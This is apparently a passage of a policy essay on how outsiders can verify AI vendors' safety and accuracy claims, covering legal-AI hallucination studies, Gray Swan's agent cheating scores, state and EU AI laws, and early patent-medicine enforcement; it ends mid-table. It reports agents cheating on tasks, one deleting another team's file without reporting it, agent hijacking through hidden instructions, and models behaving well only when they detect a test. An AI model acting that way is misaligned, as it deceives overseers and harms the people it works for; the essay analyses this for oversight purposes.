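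Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to these tools and to GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model, and checked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or cited a source that did not support its claim. They had preregistered the questions, putting them on record before the test, so they could not drop the ones that spoiled their results. They did not count two of the most striking errors in the paper because both came from earlier trial runs.

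The publishers' tools did better than GPT-4, but they still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. LexisNexis's tool did best, answering 65% accurately. The Westlaw tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools. In one answer, it made up a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, shows why a single error rate is not enough to judge a tool. It hallucinated about as often as LexisNexis's tool, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete because it either declined to answer or gave no proper source. If about 17% of its answers were hallucinations and fewer than 40% were complete, more than two in five of the complete answers were wrong.

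LexisNexis could argue that its advertisement promised accurate "linked legal citations", not accurate answers. In one of the trial runs, its tool applied a test for abortion laws from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A link to *Casey* would have led to a real case, but a lawyer who relied on the answer would still have been wrong about the law. The FTC would reject this defence if reasonable buyers took the advertisement to promise accurate answers, though the buyers here are lawyers, who are trained to read wording closely.

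The study refutes the broad claim, since one hallucination is enough to do that. Its percentages are weaker evidence of how often the tools err in everyday use. With about 200 questions, each rate could be off by five or six percentage points by chance. More importantly, Magesh and colleagues wrote the questions partly to find the tools' weaknesses, so a lawyer asking routine questions might have seen fewer errors.

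The figures are also out of date. They describe the products in the first half of 2024, and AI models have improved a lot since. A lawyer choosing a tool today would need somebody to run the test again, with new questions in case the old ones are now in the training data. The researchers updated their paper in June 2024 to add the Westlaw tool.

They also complain that legal AI tools have far more restrictive terms of use than AI systems in other fields. The 1906 Act gave makers no comparable control over the government's samples.

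### A model with fewer hacking skills than it might have had

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in late October 2026. Moonshot said it had left material about cyberattacks out of the training data to make the model less useful to criminals. As a result, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

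Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account of the hacking tests unusually frank, but pointed out that it appeared in a launch post rather than a technical report, and that nobody outside the company could check the numbers until it released the weights, which it did in early November.

A tester can now download the model, run it on the same hacking tasks and see whether it scores about 81%. Moonshot cannot change a copy that somebody else already holds, so the result will stay reproducible. Most customers could not sensibly run the test themselves, though a university could rent the machines to do it. According to Maier, the previous model, Kimi K3, had 2.8 trillion weights, and the new one appears to use the same base. Even at half a byte per weight, the file would be 1.4 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold in memory.

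The reduction is harder to check than the 81%, because a tester would also need the version that scored 90.5%, and Moonshot released only the one that scored 81%. The size of the reduction may also be uncertain. If the test had 100 tasks and Moonshot ran each once, a fall from 90.5% to 81% would be borderline statistically significant, although comparing the two versions task by task would make the result more precise.

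The word "cut" can also mislead. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot had "reduced the cyber-offensive capabilities of its newest model", and a reader could easily conclude that the new model was worse at hacking than the old one. But Kimi K3 had scored 33% on the same test, according to Constantin, so the best score available to someone downloading a Kimi model rose from 33% to 81%. Moonshot was comparing its product with a more dangerous one it could have released. It can fairly want credit for that, but a company that advertised the reduction as a safety improvement without mentioning the 33% would be omitting the figure most buyers would want.

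Public weights also complicate safety claims. Anyone who downloads the model can train it on the material that Moonshot left out, and may recover much of the lost skill. A test of the original file can confirm what Moonshot shipped, but its customers may end up using, or facing, an altered version.

### Gray Swan's cheating scores

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that compares many models on the same safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and gives each of 20 models a score averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting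 the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be luck. The order near the top is much less certain. Faisal gives the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%, so it might cheat nearly as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra or about as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats help less than they seem to, because an agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 will score 4% however many times the tester runs it. A different set of 25 scenarios might have included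 none that led the same agent to cheat, or it might have included three.

The scores also depend heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that were told any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that had no earlier work by teammates to look at, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In large networks, the cheating rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others. OpenAI could truthfully advertise that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on Gray Swan's test. But to tell businesses that the model cheats less than 1% of the time, it would need evidence from conditions like theirs, including teams of agents that can see one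 another's work.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders must largely trust its choice of scenarios and its judgement of what counts as cheating. But it publishes its results for free, by model and environment, so anyone can recalculate the averages or see whether a few environments account for a bad score.

Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks may be current or potential customers. It might go easy on them, or it might exaggerate the dangers, since worried companies buy more testing. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It is also developing 12 more tests with the chipmaker Nvidia, which makes its own models. The partnership has not obviously helped Nvidia, as one of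 its models did very badly on Gray Swan's test of whether outsiders can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads.

A court would want more evidence of a tester's independence than a policy. The Bureau of Chemistry's analysts had no liniment companies as clients, and the government vouched for their results under oath. If the FTC wanted to use a cheating score against a developer, it could ask a second laboratory, one with no AI developers as clients, to repeat the test on the version then on sale. Gray Swan would have to share its private scenarios with that laboratory, and the developer's lawyers would surely ask to see them too.

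## Safety claims that outsiders cannot test

A second laboratory could repeat Gray Swan's cheating test because the models it covers are sold to the public. Other safety claims concern models that the company does not sell, or failures so rare that a customer could test for years without learning whether the claim was true. In 2024, the attorney general of Texas challenged a Dallas company's claim about a very rare failure.

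### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells hospitals an AI product that drafts summaries of patients' care. According to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below one in 100,000, which is the same limit. At least four large Texas hospitals used the product, and Pieces had announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the advertised limit, about 54 of those summaries would contain a severe error.

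To support such a claim, a tester has to read so many summaries that a clean record would be surprising if the claim were false. Suppose each summary has the same chance p of containing a severe error, independently of the others. The chance of finding no errors in n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester sets that chance at 5% and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for a tiny p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So zero failures in n trials supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A claim of "under one in 100,000" needs about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. A doctor who took ten minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

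A product that meets its advertised limit could easily fail this test. If its true error rate were one in 200,000, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of producing 300,000 summaries without an error. A tester can allow for a few errors, but only with a larger sample.

| Severe errors found | Summaries needed to support "under 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
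| 3 | 775,000 |

Reviewers also miss errors. If the doctor noticed only half of the severe ones, finding none in 300,000 summaries would support an upper limit of two per 100,000, twice the rate Pieces advertised.

Disproving the claim could take far less work. If one summary in 1,000 contained a severe error, a reviewer who read 3,000 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. If the error rate were at the advertised limit, the chance would be 3%. The reading would take about 500 hours. But the summaries are part of confidential hospital records, so a newspaper couldn't buy 3,000 of them.

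An outsider would also need to know what Pieces meant by "severe" and what unit it used for the error rate. A wrong dose might count as severe only if it could kill the patient, or only if no nurse corrected it first. If the rate is one error per 100,000 statements and each summary makes 20 statements, about one summary in 5,000 contains an error, or more than 1,000 of the 5.4 million summaries.

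Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024 (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*). In late August, Texas and Pieces had asked a district court to approve it (Holland & Knight, 2024). Texas called the metrics "likely inaccurate" and relied on its ordinary consumer protection law. Pieces agreed either to define the metrics clearly in its advertising (Manatt, *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*) or to have an outside auditor substantiate them (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

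Because the case settled, neither side had to show in court what the rate was. A hospital can learn from a published definition what Pieces counted, but it still has to trust the count. An auditor with access to the records and enough time to read them could check it.

### What outsiders cannot buy

Customers cannot test a model that a developer uses only in its own offices, just as they could not have tested liniment that never left Stanley's factory. Such a model can still do harm, as the break-ins behind the FTC's inquiry showed. If the developer says the model is safely contained, the evidence comes from its own staff or from people it has chosen to let in.

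Some claims are about how a company made its model. Moonshot, for example, said it had left material about cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. A tester can measure how well the model hacks, but a low score would not show whether the material was left out or the model was trained on it and then learned to refuse. The best evidence is in Moonshot's own records.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI developer could create a similar product by accident, because a model trained on a lot of writing about AI tests may learn their usual signs, such as a company with an invented name or a password left in plain view, and behave well when it detects them.

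Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Only about 50 of 1,000 tests would show how it behaves in real work, and it would have about a 60% chance of passing all 1,000. If it did, a tester who counted all 1,000 would conclude that the rate was below 0.3%, when it is really 1%. More tests of the same kind would help only slowly. The tester would do better to use tasks copied from real work, or to look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test.

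What a tester can check therefore depends on the access the developer allows.

| What the tester can use | What the tester can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The product on sale | How it treats ordinary customers | Unreleased models, and abilities that the safeguards block |
| The model with its safeguards off | What it could do if the safeguards failed | How well the safeguards work |
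| The weights | Whether retraining brings back a missing skill, and perhaps whether the model recognises tests | How the developer made it |
| Training and test records | Whether the developer did what it says, and which results it left out | Anything the developer never recorded |

The Bureau of Chemistry needed only a bottle of Stanley's liniment to check his claims. Governments need more than the product itself to check claims about advanced AI, and several have recently passed laws to get it.

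### What California and New York make developers publish

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier" developers, those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

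The statute also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including unreleased ones. The public has no right to see those summaries, and developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish.

SB 53 does not require a developer to let anyone test a model. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outside assessors, but a developer could probably comply by describing an approach that gives the assessors little to do.

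SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. The ban extends beyond advertising to the technical safety reports that the FTC might have trouble reaching. It applies to every frontier developer, although the penalty clause names only the large ones.

The ban has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added it while narrowing the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The exception is less generous than the Sherley Amendment of 1912, which did not penalize sellers who sincerely believed in a useless remedy. A developer that had never tested its model might honestly believe the model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, but would struggle to argue that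 saying so was reasonable. The statute does not specify which side has to prove good faith and reasonableness.

The FTC's substantiation rule is stricter than California's SB 53 in one respect, because a company can break it by making an untested claim that turns out to be true. To penalize a statement under SB 53, the state's attorney general has to show that it was false or misleading, even if nobody outside the company has examined the model it describes.

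The ban is also narrow. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A false promise that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would fall outside this definition, and so would a false claim about the hallucination rate of hospital software.

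In a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong, one writer objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That is plausible for interviews and blog posts, where silence is the safest course. But large developers must publish reports when they release a model, and they can't stay silent in those. They can still keep the summaries short and cautious, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

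New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains the same ban and exception as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Act requires slightly more in the framework than California does. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), while in California it must describe only how it "approaches" the subject. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, according to the bill on the New York State Senate's website. The office could eventually demand much fuller evidence, though the Act doesn't expressly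 give it access to models.

Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. If a model broke into a website without hurting anyone, its developer would probably have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Developers do not have to report deception that a test was designed to provoke.

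Employees may be a better source of evidence. California protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. Their reports could reveal evidence from training records that customers would not see. New York's Act has no such protection.

### Auditors in Illinois and Washington

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, repeats the ban on false statements and adds an independent audit. It is the only one of the three state laws to require an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, according to another analysis from the California State Assembly. The final law left this out. Illinois's requirement starts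 in 2028, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks each year whether a large developer has complied with one section of the law, which includes the duty to publish a framework and follow it. A developer could pass by following a weak framework. The same section bans false statements, so the auditor could reasonably compare the company's public statements with its internal test results, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model.

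It gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted copies of published documents. Whether "materials" includes the model itself is unclear. The developer may require the auditor to do all reading on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. Those limits would make it difficult for an auditor to recalculate a failure rate from 300,000 test records.

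The developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted version to the attorney general. The summaries of a developer's own risk assessments must be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". A researcher could use the summaries to compare companies' figures quickly, but not to check whether the figures were right.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the start date leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit first to find and fix problems. This advice is sensible and may make the models safer, but the Act would not require a company to publish the trial's findings.

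Some developers have promised audits sooner. Under a voluntary accord signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so they may have to choose auditors before they know those standards. Failing to hire an auditor would not itself break any statute, although the FTC might treat the broken promise as deceptive.

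### The European power to demand a model

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the 1906 power to take a sample. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets a tester's software send questions to the model, or through other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses can face a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

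These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and allow models to be evaluated before release, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission's draft procedural rules listed deeper kinds of access, including access to a model's weights and the computers that run it.

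Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model if the information it has already gathered is insufficient to judge whether the provider is complying with the Act, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A doubtful advertisement alone is not grounds for an evaluation. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

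When the Commission requests special access, the company also learns that a test is coming, whereas an official could buy Stanley's liniment without telling him. The Commission could guard against a model specially prepared for the test by sending some of the same questions through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers.

It may not have the staff to do this often. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers were about to take effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

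### Eight states and ChatGPT

A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose records. In October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a separate state court, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). All but Arizona's are Republicans. Because they relied on general consumer protection laws, they don't have to show a catastrophic risk. They are seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

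The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and coached people to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also allege the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Florida had sued in June, and its Attorney General also accused OpenAI of falsely assuring users that its product was safe.

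OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, but that no system could be perfect. It said it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, and Fortune notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before then. The states said it was far from clear that the new version was less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

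Even if the states prove that the harmful conversations took place, this would disprove only a promise that ChatGPT never gives dangerous advice. A chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day and went badly wrong in one in a million would do so 100 times a day. Much will therefore depend on what OpenAI told people, and on whether a parent would have understood "safe" to allow for 100 such failures a day.

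The allegation about testing is easier to settle from documents. OpenAI's records should show what its staff tested before each release, what they found and whether anyone overruled them. Customers can't see those records, but a court can order OpenAI to give them to the states and can make its employees testify. But the process is slow, and courts often let companies keep such documents confidential.

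### Chemists for hire

Most of these arrangements require the public to trust an expert instead of the company. Sellers of patent medicines used such experts too. *Quack Chemists* (1871) reprints part of an attack on these chemists by Professor F. W. Clark. He described a well-known New England chemist who barely glanced at a new remedy, asked its owner what was in it, wrote the answer down as a certificate of analysis and took his fee.

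Other chemists worded their claims more carefully. They certified that they had "examined" a remedy and found nothing harmful in it, which was literally true, though they had only looked at it and smelled it. They then praised the remedy, and Clark said the strength of their praise depended on the fee. One chemist recommended a lamp fuel as much less explosive than similar products he had examined, even though its vapour could catch fire from a lamp ten feet away. Clark allowed that the comparison might have been accurate. An evaluator today could also accurately describe a dangerous AI model as safer than its rivals.

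Clark, a critic of chemists, liked a good story and did not say how many certificates were false. But he observed that honest chemists avoided this kind of work partly because they did not want to be mistaken for quacks. If early AI audits get a bad reputation, the best evaluators may stay away for the same reason.

Appointing official testers did not solve the problem. An 1846 Massachusetts law let the governor appoint sworn assayers to test ores and metals, and whoever ordered a test paid for it. By 1857, state assayers' certificates were appearing in advertisements for whiskey and a tonic called Peruvian Syrup. *The Duties of State Assayers in Relation to Quack Medicines* (1857) reprints a piece from a Boston medical journal whose writer could find no law that gave assayers this work and doubted that their analysis could tell one whiskey from another.

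Illinois has dealt with some of these abuses. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest among the staff. A chemist would have sold fewer certificates if he had been required to disclose that he had only smelled the product.

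But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient. The Act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether it would stop a company such as Gray Swan from auditing a developer that already buys its private evaluations.

Publicly funded evaluators have other difficulties. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't need fees from developers, but it needs their permission to test a model with its safeguards off. An evaluator in that position may hesitate to publish findings that could lead developers to deny it access to the next model. The European Commission has public money and a legal right to request access, but its small staff can examine only a few models closely.

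Illinois could make auditors less dependent on developers without spending much itself. The Act already charges large developers a share of the state's cost of administering it. Legislators could pay auditors from a similar fee and let the state assign them, provided it had officials able to judge their competence. A second auditor could then repeat a random tenth of the first auditor's checks, using the original records. This would probably have caught the New England chemist, who could support his analysis only with the seller's own list of ingredients.

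## Settlements without admission, fines and publicity

Few of the sellers accused of false claims went to trial. Stanley pleaded nolo contendere, and Workado, Cox Media Group and Pieces Technologies settled. Such deals save time, but they give customers less than a verdict would have, and some cost the seller very little.

### What a nolo plea keeps out of court

When a defendant pleads nolo contendere in a criminal case, the judge can convict and sentence him as if he had pleaded guilty, so the court in Rhode Island could fine Stanley without a trial. Unlike a guilty plea, a nolo plea cannot be used as evidence against the defendant in another case under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 410. Pleas, Plea Discussions, and Related Statements* (2011). Congress enacted the rule in 1975, long after Stanley's plea, but its drafters described avoiding an admission of guilt as the plea's main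 traditional feature. Gurevich's *Justice Department's Policy Of Opposing Nolo Contendere Pleas* traces the plea to medieval England.

Suppose one of Stanley's customers had treated frostbite with the liniment instead of seeing a doctor, and lost two toes. If Stanley had pleaded guilty, her lawyer could have offered the plea as an admission that the label was false. After a nolo plea, she would have had to prove the label was false herself. She could still have called the government's chemist, because the rule excludes only the plea, not the facts behind it. Most customers had lost only 50 cents, which was too little to justify a lawsuit whatever the plea.

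The Justice Department now tells federal prosecutors to consent to these pleas only "in the most unusual circumstances" and with a senior official's approval. The policy dates from 1953, according to *Memorandum Opinion Accepting Plea of Nolo Contendere*, in which Sachs, a federal judge, accepted the plea over the US attorney's objection. Michigan's version of the evidence rule, *Rule 410 Pleas, Plea Discussions, and Related Statements*, has an exception for defendants who later sue someone. If a seller pleaded nolo over a false label and then sued a newspaper for calling the label false, the newspaper might be able to use his plea in its defence.

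### What a consent order adds

An FTC consent order is civil, so nobody is convicted. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, which is far short of proof. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a company that settles can either admit the findings of fact and legal conclusions that FTC staff propose, or admit only the facts that give the agency jurisdiction and agree that the decision need not contain findings. A company that fears lawsuits from customers has a reason to choose the second option. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) still lets a company state that it signed only to settle and admits no violation. In return, the company gives up the right to challenge the order in court.

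The company also takes on duties that Stanley never had. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) sets out the agency's proposed order for the seller of an AI-text detector. Within a day of making a claim about how well such a product works, Workado would have to post a description of its evidence on the relevant web page. It would also have to email customers about the settlement, file compliance reports and keep certain records. Most of the order would last 20 years.

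| | Stanley's nolo plea (criminal) | FTC order against Workado (civil) | Texas settlement with Pieces (civil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | None usable in a later case | Normally none, apart from jurisdiction | None; Pieces denied wrongdoing |
| Findings of fact | A conviction, but no trial of the evidence | Normally none | None by a court |
| Money | $20 and costs | None | None reported |
| Future duties | None beyond obeying the Act | Evidence for each claim, public notice of it, records and reports | Define its error rates clearly or have an auditor substantiate them |
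| Use by injured buyers | They had to prove the label false | They learn of the case but must prove their own | They must prove the error rate from hospital records |

The clearest improvement over Stanley's case is that Workado has continuing duties, so another claim without evidence would violate the order it signed. If Stanley had shipped another misbranded batch, prosecutors would have had to prove a new offence from the beginning, though he would have faced a higher maximum fine.

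Buyers gain less, because they can't sue under section 5 of the FTC Act and must rely on state law or their contracts. Someone whose work the detector wrongly flagged as AI-written could use the FTC's complaint as a guide to what to look for, but would still have to prove that the result was wrong and caused harm.

### From $20 to $1,000

Stanley's $20 fine, the price of 40 bottles, was a tenth of the $200 maximum for a first offence. Other sellers who entered the same plea paid fines ranging from $10, for Tweed's Liniment, to $1,000.

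A company in Iowa paid $20 and costs over two tinctures in the FDA's *Misbranding of tincture of aconite root and tincture of nux vomica* (1937), the same fine Stanley had received two decades earlier. Another company paid $25 for three products, including one called Wonderful Liniment, according to the FDA's *Misbranding of Trask's Treatment for Constipation, Van Ogden Gargle* (1938). An Ohio man paid $50 and costs in the FDA's *Misbranding of C. L. Sheppard's Magic liniment* (1934), and a drug company paid $210 and costs in the FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of mineral oil* (1936).

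The larger fines were totals across several counts. In the FDA's *Notice of Judgment No. 2732*, the sellers of a drink called Wild Cherry Bracer and other products paid $50 on each of three counts and $40 on each of ten, or $550 in all. The $1,000 fine appears in the FDA's *Misbranding of Sayman's Healing Salve, Dr. Sayman's Liniment*, and must have covered at least four counts, since the Act capped fines at $300 per count even for repeat offenders.

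Pleading guilty didn't obviously lead to a larger fine. A Tennessee seller who pleaded guilty paid $100 and costs, according to the FDA's *Misbranding of Brown's stock powders and Brown's nerve and bone liniment* (1921). These cases are a handful from an archive of many thousands, so they illustrate the range of fines but aren't a reliable guide to the average.

### When cheating pays

A simple rule for judging such fines is that cheating pays when the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught:

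gain > penalty × chance of getting caught

Nobody knows how much Stanley earned from his label, so the extra income, sales and odds of being caught used here are invented. Suppose the false claims brought him an extra 10 cents a bottle. He would have earned back a $20 fine after 200 bottles. If he had a one in ten chance of being caught in a given year, the expected fine was only $2, or the extra income from 20 bottles. On sales of 10,000 bottles a year, the claims would have brought in $1,000. At those odds, the fine would have had to exceed $10,000, 50 times the legal maximum for a first offence, to make the claims unprofitable on average.

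The rule leaves out lawyers' fees, the risk of prison for a second offence, and the loss of goods, which could cost far more than a fine. *Misbranding of "Jackson's Magic Balsam"*, a notice signed by Acting Secretary of Agriculture Carl Vrooman, concerns ten cases of the balsam that officials seized in Charleston, South Carolina. The cases held 2,880 packages, which would have sold for $720 at 25 cents each, or 36 times Stanley's fine. The court ordered a marshal to destroy them. Nobody claimed the goods, though, and the loss may have fallen on a dealer instead of the maker.

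It is unclear whether small fines stopped people from offending again. They may have failed with Claude M. Stanley of Minneapolis, who was fined twice under the later Act of 1938. The FDA's *Misbranding of Lambert's Powders* (1948) records that he pleaded guilty and paid $50 over goods dated July 1940. The FDA's *Misbranding of Lambert's Tablets and Lambert's Powders* (1945) records another guilty plea and $50 fine, plus a year's probation, over the same powders dated July 1943. But neither entry dates his pleas, so he may not yet have paid the first fine when he shipped the second batch.

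The rule also assumes that the seller knows he is cheating. A seller who believes his own claims doesn't weigh the fine against the gain, so a large fine helps only if it frightens him into testing his product.

### A first offence that may cost nothing

The penalty in the formula is normally zero for a first violation of section 5. Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* notes that the FTC cannot obtain monetary penalties for one. Workado's settlement had no monetary component, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*. The company had to pay its lawyers and will have to pay for compliance. If these costs total less than it earned from advertising 98% accuracy, making the claim was profitable, even if the FTC was certain to notice it.

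Refunds used to fill some of this gap. The FTC would go straight to federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act and ask for customers' money back. It won an award of $1.27 billion this way against the payday lender Scott Tucker, according to Morrison Foerster (2021). In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award, holding that section 13(b) lets a court order a company to stop a practice but not to pay money back.

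The FTC now needs two cases to win refunds for an ordinary first violation, as the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains. It must first obtain a final cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceeding, then go to federal court under section 19 and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent".

This brings back part of the problem that the Sherley Amendment created. The newer test is easier to meet, because the FTC doesn't have to show what the seller actually believed. But a developer might claim, based on a careless test, to block 99.9% of dangerous requests. Unless a reasonable person would have seen that the claim was dishonest, the developer may have to withdraw it but still get to keep the money. The US Chamber of Commerce favours this protection and has suggested putting the same test into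 section 13(b) if Congress restores refunds there. This would keep companies from losing large sums over honest mistakes, but the customers misled by those mistakes would go without refunds.

A company can agree to pay anyway, as Cox Media Group and its two partners did. Even a full refund is a weak deterrent on its own, because a seller with a one-in-ten chance of having to return the gain keeps nine-tenths of it on average.

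The FTC can also win money when a company breaks one of its specific trade rules. It charged Air AI, which sold business services, with breaking the rules on telemarketing and business opportunities. The proposed order included an $18 million judgment, but the company and its operators could not pay that, so the FTC settled for $50,000. A larger judgment would not have deterred them any more, because they didn't have the money.

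Other remedies can cost a seller future income. Some of Evolv's school customers got 60 days to cancel their contracts for its weapons scanners, according to Everything-PR.

A second offence is much more expensive, because the maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC order is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. If a court treated each day that a false claim stayed online as a separate violation, the maximum for 30 days would be about $1.6 million.

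### Fixed fines and fines that grow

New York's RAISE Act, which forbids certain false statements about catastrophic risk, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. It defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, or less than a day's worth. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would take in $1 million in about ten minutes. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

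The table shows the expected penalty if the chance of getting caught is one in ten and the authorities impose the maximum.

| | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Developer with $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
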